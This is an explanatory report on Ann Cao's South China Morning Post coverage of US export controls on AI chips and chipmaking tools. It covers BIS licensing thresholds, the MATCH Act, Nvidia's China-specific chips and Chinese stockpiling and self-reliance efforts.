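# Ann Cao's reporting on US chip export controls and Chinese AI

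## Who is Ann Cao, and which export controls does she cover?

Ann Cao is a technology reporter for the *South China Morning Post* (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. She works from Shanghai and writes mostly about China's chip industry, internet companies and artificial intelligence (AI) firms. Since 2022, those businesses have been subject to a series of US export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its rules on China mainly cover AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, and the machines that make them.

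### Her post and her output

Cao covers technology start-ups and policies in Shanghai and eastern China, according to the newspaper's author feed (2026). She holds a master's degree in journalism from the University of Hong Kong. Her author page at Hong Kong Free Press, a news site, dates from that course and also lists a BA in Business Economics from the University of Liverpool.

Her location helps explain her subjects. Shanghai is home to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, and to several young firms that design AI chips. A reporter covering the region's start-ups from there will write about semiconductors even when US export rules haven't just changed.

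The feed lists 50 items from 15 February to 13 May 2026. Cao wrote 33 alone and co-wrote 17. Only three are mainly about export controls. On 26 February she reported that Nvidia, the US company that dominates the AI chip market, had not yet earned any revenue in China from its H200, a powerful chip that Washington had agreed two months earlier to let it sell there. On 8 April she covered the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press US allies to tighten their own controls on chipmaking equipment. On 11 May, shortly before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, she and Ji Siqi described his choice between tightening the chip controls and relaxing them.

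Judging by their headlines and summaries, another 24 items are about chips, related materials and circuit boards, or large computing clusters. They include SMIC's plans for the year, the first annual results of the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX since their stock market listings, and a shortage of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits. The remaining 23 cover Alibaba's cloud business, food-delivery losses, robotaxis, Xiaomi phones and replays at the Winter Olympics.

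The controls are background in most of Cao's chip stories. Nine of the 24 have "self-sufficiency" or "self-reliance" in the headline or summary, but only one of those nine summaries, on the packaging firm SJ Semiconductor, explicitly mentions US restrictions. The stories usually link policy to business with the word "amid". For example, Cao and Ben Jiang reported that Biren's revenue rose 207.2 per cent in 2025 amid China's push for chip self-sufficiency, which leaves open how much of the growth the controls caused. When an article includes a judgement of US policy, Cao usually attributes it to a source. In her report on the MATCH Act, analysts called the bill a fresh escalation.

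The sample covers only three months, an uneventful period for US rules between a loosening of the H200 controls in January 2026 and new BIS guidance at the end of May. The low count of control stories may therefore reflect the timing more than her interests.

### Why a government would restrict chips and the tools that make them

Training a large AI model takes so many calculations that developers spread them over thousands of chips running at once. A developer with fewer or weaker chips must train smaller models, wait longer, or find ways to use computing power more efficiently. Computing power is also easier to control than the other things AI development requires, because advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can design or manufacture. Methods and expertise spread more easily, since researchers publish their work and engineers change jobs.

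When BIS issued its first broad rules in October 2022, it gave military reasons, saying that advanced chips and supercomputers help China develop weapons and speed up military planning. Lawyers now describe a wider aim. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces a steady if halting expansion of the controls since then. The firm sees this expansion as part of an effort to keep companies headquartered in China from obtaining the computing power for frontier AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

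If the United States restricted only chips, China could get around the controls by making its own. The controls would even help Chinese manufacturers by removing their strongest foreign competitor. So the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment, especially machines for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Chinese factories depend on foreign suppliers more for lithography than for any other step.

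The policy works best if computing power is the scarce input, Chinese firms cannot soon replace what they lose, and the delay is worth the sales that US companies forgo. Critics contest these assumptions. On the second, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports analysts' view that the latest rules set Chinese AI back in the near term but also turn home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority. Both effects can be real, and which one matters more depends on how quickly Chinese chips improve.

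Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagree over how strictly to limit China's access, according to *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews. The dispute has extended to the drafting of rules. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of announcing a rule it had not written. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

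### How a licence requirement works

Most of the controls are licence requirements, which are more flexible than bans. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises them. According to a November 2026 notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, the act covers exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. It also lets BIS list foreign companies and product uses that it considers a threat to national security. The best-known list of companies is the Entity List.

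An exporter starts by classifying the product. Advanced AI chips fall under control number 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use, because any of these can trigger a license requirement. China is in the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS labels D:5. For many purposes, the location of a buyer's parent company matters as much as the delivery address.

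If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for the product. BIS nearly always refuses a licence under a "presumption of denial", but may grant one under "case-by-case review". It can tighten or loosen a control by changing this policy, without changing the list of controlled products. It can also send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without issuing a public rule. Nvidia has received two such letters about China, in 2022 and 2025, and disclosed both in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

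Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but US export controls can still apply to them because the foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods that depend on US technology.

Approval figures are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies have, because a licence allows a delivery but doesn't guarantee it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a committee of the House of Representatives released in November. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". The seller may withhold the chips, as Nvidia has since done with the H200, or the Chinese government may refuse them.

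The rule of November 2026 targets remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in a data centre abroad, and Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that such centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. BIS controls the movement and use of goods, so the rule regulates rentals indirectly, by controlling the chips. Morrison Foerster explain that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. An operator who bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese firm can also come under the rule.

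"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the BIS measure of computing power. To find a chip's score, one multiplies its operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia rates its H100, a chip from 2022, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator who rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites exceeds the threshold, although neither site would on its own. Chinese companies are now building what the industry calls 10,000-card clusters, systems that link 10,000 or more AI chips. With H100s, a cluster of that size would be about thirteen times the threshold.

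### The rounds since 2022

The H20 in the table below is a chip with reduced computing power that Nvidia designed for China to meet the October 2023 limits.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | The US government notifies Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools bound for China, and restricts the support that US citizens and residents may give to advanced chipmaking there. |
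| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens its technical limits and so catches chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and more chipmaking tools to the controls, and puts 140 more entities on the Entity List. |
| 9 April 2025 | The government notifies Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China. |
| July–August 2025 | Washington reverses course: it promises H20 licences in July and begins to issue them in August. |
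| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the revenue goes to the US government. |
| January 2026 | BIS relaxes its licensing rules for the H200 and similar chips. |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for advanced AI chips. |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of its Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. |
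| 19 November 2026 | The rule on remote access takes effect, with new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. |

Export controls have tightened over four years, but not steadily, and some of the most ambitious rules hardly operated. BIS published the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to extend its restrictions from listed companies to the firms they own, and suspended it within six weeks. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of the text until November 2026.

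For a year and a half, companies had a rule on the books that the government had promised not to enforce. According to Morrison Foerster, this left it unclear whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance still applied. The guidance of 31 May 2026 came while this was still unclear. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raised the possibility that Chinese firms had used an 18-month gap in enforcement to buy Nvidia's newest chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence, and noted that Trump officials disputed whether any gap had existed. Cao's SCMP colleague Howard Liu found lawyers whose view was closer to the officials'. According to his *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026), they saw the document as more a clarification than a new curb, since older rules already kept those subsidiaries from buying such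 chips freely. Beijing still criticised it. The lawyers' reading seems safer on what the law required, but it does not settle what companies bought while they thought the law was in doubt.

The November rule has started a similar argument about past activity. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers significant but contestable. Operators above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep providing the service.

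## What has she reported about the controls on chipmaking?

### The US persons rule

Most of the rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 concern goods, but the US persons rule bars US citizens and residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Cao described this rule the following week in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*.

Whether someone needs a licence depends on who they are, what they do and which factory they support. "US persons" include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, US companies, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule covers support for the "development or production" of chips, so shipping or servicing equipment can count. The factory must be in China and make advanced chips. For processors, BIS defined these as chips of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations or smaller (a lower number means denser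 circuits). It set separate limits for memory chips. A US citizen who services an etching machine at such a factory needs a licence even if a Chinese company built the machine. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, noted that export controls on China had never extended to individuals before.

Cao wrote that the rule did not mention employment but was worded broadly enough to cover it. She reviewed executive profiles published by publicly listed Chinese chip companies and found dozens of US citizens. Several had worked in the American semiconductor industry and become citizens before returning to China. The six companies she named were AmLogic, Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), 3Peak, Starpower Semiconductor, ACM Research and Halo Microelectronics.

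AMEC and ACM Research were more exposed to the rule because they make machines for chip factories, so an American executive there could easily end up supporting an advanced plant. It was much less clear how the rule applied to executives at AmLogic and 3Peak, which design chips that other companies manufacture.

Cao's sources expected the new controls to cause problems but could not say how serious they would be. The Chinese research firm JW Insights thought "US person" might prove one of the most influential terms in the controls. Ruan Donghui, a lawyer at Dentons, thought the controls might cause difficulties for staff who were US citizens or permanent residents, though the details of implementation remained unclear.

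Some companies acted before the details were available. Naura, a Chinese chip equipment maker, told its American employees to stop working on research projects immediately, according to an SCMP report that Gordon cites. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, told its US-based staff to halt all contact with Chinese customers. Neither company was on Cao's list, and both acted within a week of the announcement, so their decisions are better evidence of caution than of what the rule required.

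The rule did not apply to Dutch or Japanese engineers. The NZ Herald later reported that Chinese companies faced far fewer restrictions when they hired from US allies. In the same article, Kevin Wolf, an export control specialist at the law firm Akin Gump, argued that allied governments needed to stop their companies from servicing advanced chip production in China.

### Stockpiling while the allies negotiated

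Washington had reached an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on tool exports by early 2023, but the new rules took longer, and Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. The SCMP's report on this, *Tech war*, is by Cao's Beijing colleague Che Pan, not by Cao. It quotes two people in the supply chain. One said that a large Beijing equipment company had filled several warehouses with materials and components, including some that US controls did not cover. The other, who bought Japanese products for Chinese customers, described orders well beyond current production needs.

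Pan noted that there was little hard data on stockpiling yet, and the latest customs figures showed a decline in imports. China imported 4,789 units of chipmaking equipment in December 2022, 35.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The US rules of October had already reduced purchases, and the rush his sources described came afterwards.

Stockpiled spare parts help a factory only if someone can install them, and the US government focused increasingly on maintenance. By February 2025 the Trump administration was pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers from maintaining equipment in China, according to Fortune (2025). The Biden administration had wanted the same thing. In November 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA had spent months arguing against US restrictions that allies did not match, because ASML and Tokyo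 Electron could keep selling where the American companies could not.

### What the MATCH Act would do

On 8 April 2026, Cao reported in "Washington pushes allies to match tougher China chip curbs under new bill" that Michael Baumgartner, a Republican in the US House of Representatives, had introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The analysts she cited saw the bill as an attempt to bring the Netherlands and Japan closer to US policy.

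The machines at issue use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. They are one generation behind the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, whose shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and the US government has worked with the Dutch since 2018 to keep them out of China, so Chinese factories rely on DUV. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They can print features of about 38 nanometres in one exposure. To get finer patterns, a factory exposes the same layer several times, which takes more machine time for each chip.

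Current Dutch rules restrict only some immersion machines. Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, explains that ASML needs a licence for the more advanced models, whereas the bill would cover all of them. A press release from the bill's sponsors in the other chamber, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, sets out the main provisions:

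- No one could sell immersion DUV machines, or tools for cryogenic etching (carving circuits at very low temperatures), to any buyer in China. The ban would apply whether the buyer made advanced or older chips.
- Five Chinese chipmakers would face wider restrictions on equipment, servicing and technical support: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory producers CXMT and YMTC.
- Allied governments would have 150 days to show progress towards matching controls. The US government could waive the deadline on national security grounds if talks needed longer.
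- If the allies did not make progress, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself by applying the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines.

ASML could not easily escape the last provision because its DUV machines use American technology, including lasers from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to US technology as the penalties for defying the rule.

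### Would cutting off servicing work?

The bill's supporters put much of their hope in cutting off maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. The Dutch and Japanese governments still allow this work, even on machines the companies could no longer sell to the same factory. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk think the equipment would stop working within a year without maintenance. Zhang Guobin, who runs the Chinese industry site Eetrend.com and has no interest in making the bill look effective, also told Asia Times that losing maintenance would hit China's chip industry severely in the near term.

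ChinaTalk's own assessment is more cautious. Most of the field engineers are Chinese citizens hired locally, and they could go to work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser source from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill doesn't make clear whether they could keep supplying it. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might fill some of the gap. In etching and deposition (adding thin layers of material to a wafer), Chinese tools are already close to what advanced production requires.

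Lithography is different because domestic production meets about 1 per cent of China's needs, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Losing engineers therefore threatens Chinese factories less than running out of parts for machines they cannot replace.

### The case for the bill and the objections

In *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security argue that chipmaking machines offer more lasting leverage than chips, because AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a machine that reaches China keeps producing them. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, argues that a countrywide ban would prevent Chinese buyers from using front companies to get around restrictions on named companies.

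The sponsors also say the bill would put American toolmakers on an equal footing with foreign rivals, which is only partly true. According to Communications Today, some provisions would go beyond the limits that Lam, Applied Materials and KLA already face, so these companies could lose sales even under equal treatment.

The cost to ASML is much larger. China supplied 27 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, and up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to a user's post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which cites the trade publication Digitimes. Egan and Nie reply that the present arrangement already helps China develop its own tools, because Chinese engineers learn from the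 foreign machines they buy and service. Both effects are plausible, since a cut-off would give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy local tools but take away some of the equipment and expertise that local toolmakers learn from.

Benson and Linafelter raise problems that the bill's sponsors barely address. Dutch and Japanese law makes it difficult to restrict goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with military uses, and 150 days may not be enough to change that. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML equipment, so the bill could reduce the supply of memory chips during a shortage in which prices rose by about 90 per cent in one quarter. China could also retaliate against the Netherlands by restricting critical minerals.

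ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with an earlier attempt to make European companies follow US restrictions. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months. The newsletter doubts that the bill would fail as those sanctions did, because it follows years of negotiation and the allies already accept some US authority over chip exports.

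Egan and Nie support the bill but concede that the allies have reason to resent it. The US government is asking foreign toolmakers to give up revenue from China while American companies are still allowed to sell some advanced AI chips there.

### From proposal to defence bill

The sponsors softened the bill within weeks of introducing it. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the revised version kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that by mid-July senators planned to add it and two bills on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

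Dutch opposition grew as the bill's chances improved. In April the Dutch trade ministry said it was not its place to comment on another country's draft laws. By early December the Dutch parliament had written to Congress urging it to reconsider (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the plan "extremely unwise" and sought European support against it.

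The bill is not yet law, but its main obstacle in Congress is gone. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed its inclusion in the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed and that negotiators have relaxed the rules on servicing. ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. The effect of this change depends on how BIS reviews the requests. Refusing nearly all of them would come close to a ban, while a lenient policy would leave Chinese factories much as they are now.

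### How Chinese manufacturers are responding

Three of Cao's articles from 2026 show Chinese companies and officials looking for ways to depend less on foreign suppliers. On 16 March she described a shift from a general push for self-sufficiency to specific materials, above all the light-sensitive chemical photoresist. The United States and Japan dominate its supply. Unlike machines, photoresist has to be replaced constantly as factories use it up, and it keeps for months rather than years, so stockpiling offers only brief protection. Fu Zhiwei, the chairman of a company in the industry, told her to expect "accelerated breakthroughs and large-scale application" in the coming years. Fu has a stake in the outcome, and his forecast doesn't include a figure for what Chinese producers can supply today.

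In April, Cao and Iris Deng wrote a second story about photoresist, reporting that chipmakers across Asia were running short of it. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut supplies of naphtha, an oil product used to make photoresist ingredients. Replacing a Japanese supplier with a Chinese one would not protect a factory from that kind of disruption.

Advanced packaging is a way for China to get more out of chips it can already make. It joins several chips, such as a processor and its memory, so closely that they work almost as a single device. On 26 February Cao reported that SJ Semiconductor, a leading Chinese company in the field, had received approval to list on Shanghai's Star Market. She presented the listing as a step towards self-reliance amid US restrictions and as part of Beijing's turn towards advanced packaging. The approval allows the company to raise money for expansion,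 but factories still need lithography to print the chips that go into the package.

In Cao's article of 11 May, SMIC founder Richard Chang warned the industry against blindly chasing the most advanced processes, such as 2 nanometres, and urged companies to invest in mature chips and specialised processes. Mature chips go into products such as cars and household appliances, and Chang regards them as important for the security of supply. China is already strong in mature chips. In March, Cao cited a projection from the trade show Semicon China that the country would have 42 per cent of world capacity for mainstream processes by 2028.

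Chang's advice suits the existing controls, which mainly target advanced production, but it would offer less protection under the MATCH Act. The bill's countrywide ban would cover immersion machines, which factories also use to make many mature chips, including those of the 28-nanometre generation. Hua Hong, one of the five companies the bill names, makes mostly mature chips.

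## What has she reported about the Nvidia chips meant for China?

China's factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips to replace imports, so its AI companies have depended heavily on Nvidia. Since 2022 Nvidia has designed a series of weaker chips for them, each meant to meet the US limits at the time. Cao wrote about the later stages of this trade in two articles on the H200 and in the May 2026 feature with Ji Siqi. Her SCMP colleagues Che Pan and Iris Deng covered earlier stages.

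### The A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia only had to get below one limit, so it made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with a data transfer rate below the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second (Fortune, 2023). Each chip could still calculate as fast as the original, although slower links hinder training because thousands of chips have to share results constantly and sit idle while they wait.

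Pan reported the launch of the A800 in late 2022, with Nvidia's assurance that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, later testified to Congress that Nvidia had made the chip by blowing fuses on A100s, which reduced their connection speed but not their processing power. Nvidia had good reason to do this, because China accounted for about a quarter of its sales, according to Pan, and the company put its losses from the ban at about $400 million for a single quarter.

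Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that sales of the two chips would defeat the purpose of the controls. The government did not stop the sales until October 2023. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s, which Nvidia could sell freely to Chinese firms.

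### How the H20 stayed under the 2023 limits

The October 2023 rule dropped the test of data speed and relied on total processing performance. Any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. The A800 scored 4,992, so it now needed one.

BIS also wanted to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. It added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip below 4,800 still needed a licence, or at least advance notice to BIS, in either of two cases:

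- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The H100's score is 15,832, rounded to 15,800 in the earlier calculation. The H20's published speed is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each chip uses about 814 square millimetres of silicon.

H100: 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H100's score is more than three times the level that triggers a licence requirement. The H20's score is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to keep as much processing power as the rule allowed. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, so a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in raw calculation.

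Neither measure includes memory. The H20 has higher memory bandwidth than the H100, meaning it can read data faster from the memory beside it.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Bandwidth matters most when a finished model answers questions (inference). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads 4,000 and can produce at most about 57, which makes it about a fifth faster, in line with IFP's figure of 20 per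 cent.

In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. Calculation then takes most of the time, and the H20 falls far behind. The same happens to a lesser degree when a chip serves many users at once, so the H20's advantage in inference depends on how a company runs its service.

IFP argued in April 2025 that the rules had fallen behind the technology. Developers now use inference to generate training data and to improve a model through trial and error, and newer models reason at length before they answer. IFP therefore wanted BIS to limit memory bandwidth as well.

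### The H20 in 2025: blocked by Washington, then by Beijing

IFP also thought the H20 sales were probably illegal already. A separate rule forbids exporting even permitted chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defines by total computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. IFP calculated that they would have to spread the chips over some 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each, to comply with the rule. This is a strong reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove what the companies intended to build.

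Shortly after IFP published its paper, Nvidia disclosed that the H20 now needed a licence. The government told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*, a Reuters report in Business Reporter. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The charge was so large because Nvidia had made the H20 only for China, and customers who could buy an H100 had little reason to want it. Nvidia also lost sales in China, which had brought in $17 billion in its previous financial year, 13 per cent of its revenue.

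In July the Trump administration reversed its decision and cleared Nvidia's H20 chip. Cao and Ji (2026) open *China’s AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bringing the news to Beijing, where he attended a banquet for 1,000 guests. The H20 still outperformed many Chinese rivals, and Chinese technology companies had built their systems around Nvidia's products. Washington seemed to have secured the company's dominance in China.

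Weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-control functions in the H20. *Nvidia denies back-door features in its H20 chips* (2025), an SCMP report without a byline reprinted by The Star, noted that the regulator gave no source or evidence for its concerns. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "back doors". The suspicion had some basis in US politics, since members of Congress had introduced a bill in May to require tracking technology in exported AI chips. But the bill was only a proposal, and Nvidia had never said that the H20 had such technology.

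American officials made matters worse for Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes how comments by Bessent, Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, spread on Chinese social media, where readers took them as an admission that Washington allowed the H20 because it was a downgraded product that would hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Fortune (2025) reports that in August the administration also asked for 15 per cent of H20 revenue, although Nvidia's finance chief said no published regulation required the payment.

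By then Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20. The warnings were strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Cao and Ji write that the security investigation led to a "de facto import ban", an apt term because Beijing put pressure on the buyers.

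### The H200: allowed in one capital, blocked in the other

When Trump cleared the H200 for China in December 2025, he said Xi Jinping had "responded positively". Nvidia called the decision "a welcome approach", according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes U.S. Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Clearing the H200 was a much larger concession than allowing the H20, because the H200 has the same processing score as the H100, which Washington had barred since 2022, and has considerably more memory.

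In *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions*, Cao reported analysts' view that approval of H200 sales would give China a much-needed boost without directly threatening domestic chipmakers. They thought demand was large enough for both Nvidia's and Chinese chips. Cao cited a Bernstein Research report that gave the H200 a score of 15,832, higher than any Chinese chip on the market. Huawei's Ascend 910C scored 12,800, or 81 per cent as much. The score somewhat overstates the Huawei chip's performance. IFP cites an estimate that the 910C reaches only about 60 per cent of the H100's performance in inference.

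Cao expected Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to benefit most, and disclosed that Alibaba owns the SCMP. Alibaba has competing interests because it buys Nvidia chips and also designs its own.

Cao reported on 26 February 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China. The company did not know whether any sales would be allowed there, but it had just had a record quarter, and demand elsewhere was strong enough that it could do without China, at least for the moment. On the same day, Cao reported that 2025 revenue had surged at Hygon and Sugon, two Chinese suppliers of chips and computers.

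Selling H200s to China requires approval from both the US and Chinese governments. BIS licenses the export, and by May 2026 it had approved about ten Chinese buyers. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must then approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

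Beijing's resistance has two plausible motives. One is security, including the fear that Washington could cut off supplies again. *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026), an SCMP article reprinted in The Star, found that many Chinese commenters saw the H200 offer as a trap to make the country dependent on American technology. The other motive is to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. That distinction makes sense as industrial policy, because Beijing would be admitting Nvidia where Chinese chips are weakest and keeping the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Fear of back doors would not explain it. Industrial policy would also help explain the cool reception for the H20, whose strength was inference.

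ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200 chips by August, and Beijing wanted most of the remaining chips to stay in Hong Kong. US export rules treat the city as part of China, but it is a separate customs territory, so a chip can reach Hong Kong under a US licence without entering the mainland market.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people cited in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By the BIS measure, they have as much processing power as 4 million H20s, roughly three times the order that had alarmed IFP. Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong could not power them. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts.

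Prices on the mainland's unofficial market show strong demand for the chips. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Small numbers of the chips have also reached the mainland through intermediaries. Beijing's policy therefore has a downside for the Chinese companies it is supposed to make more independent.

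### Who stockpiled AI chips, and why

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought chips ahead of US restrictions. Deng reported in *Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Nvidia’s AI chips* that, after the October 2023 rule, the server maker Inspur said it was "actively stocking up", and Xiamen Hongxin Electron-Tech was contacting several Nvidia distributors to meet its clients' demand.

The rush for the H20 in early 2025 was much larger. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing for a possible ban since 2024. They asked Nvidia to deliver about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA as *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. The April licence requirement stopped deliveries before Nvidia completed the order.

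*Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, by Qianer Liu of The Information, put total H20 orders at $16 billion or more for the first three months of 2025. Reuters' sources put orders since the start of the year at $18 billion. All these figures describe orders, so they overstate what the companies obtained. IFP thought about one million H20s were already in China.

Fear of a ban only partly explains the orders. DeepSeek's inexpensive models had become popular that winter, and companies needed chips to run them, Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, citing Reuters. The H20 suited that work well. Companies would have placed some of the orders without any threat from Washington, but it is hard to explain their hurry to take a year's supply by May without it.

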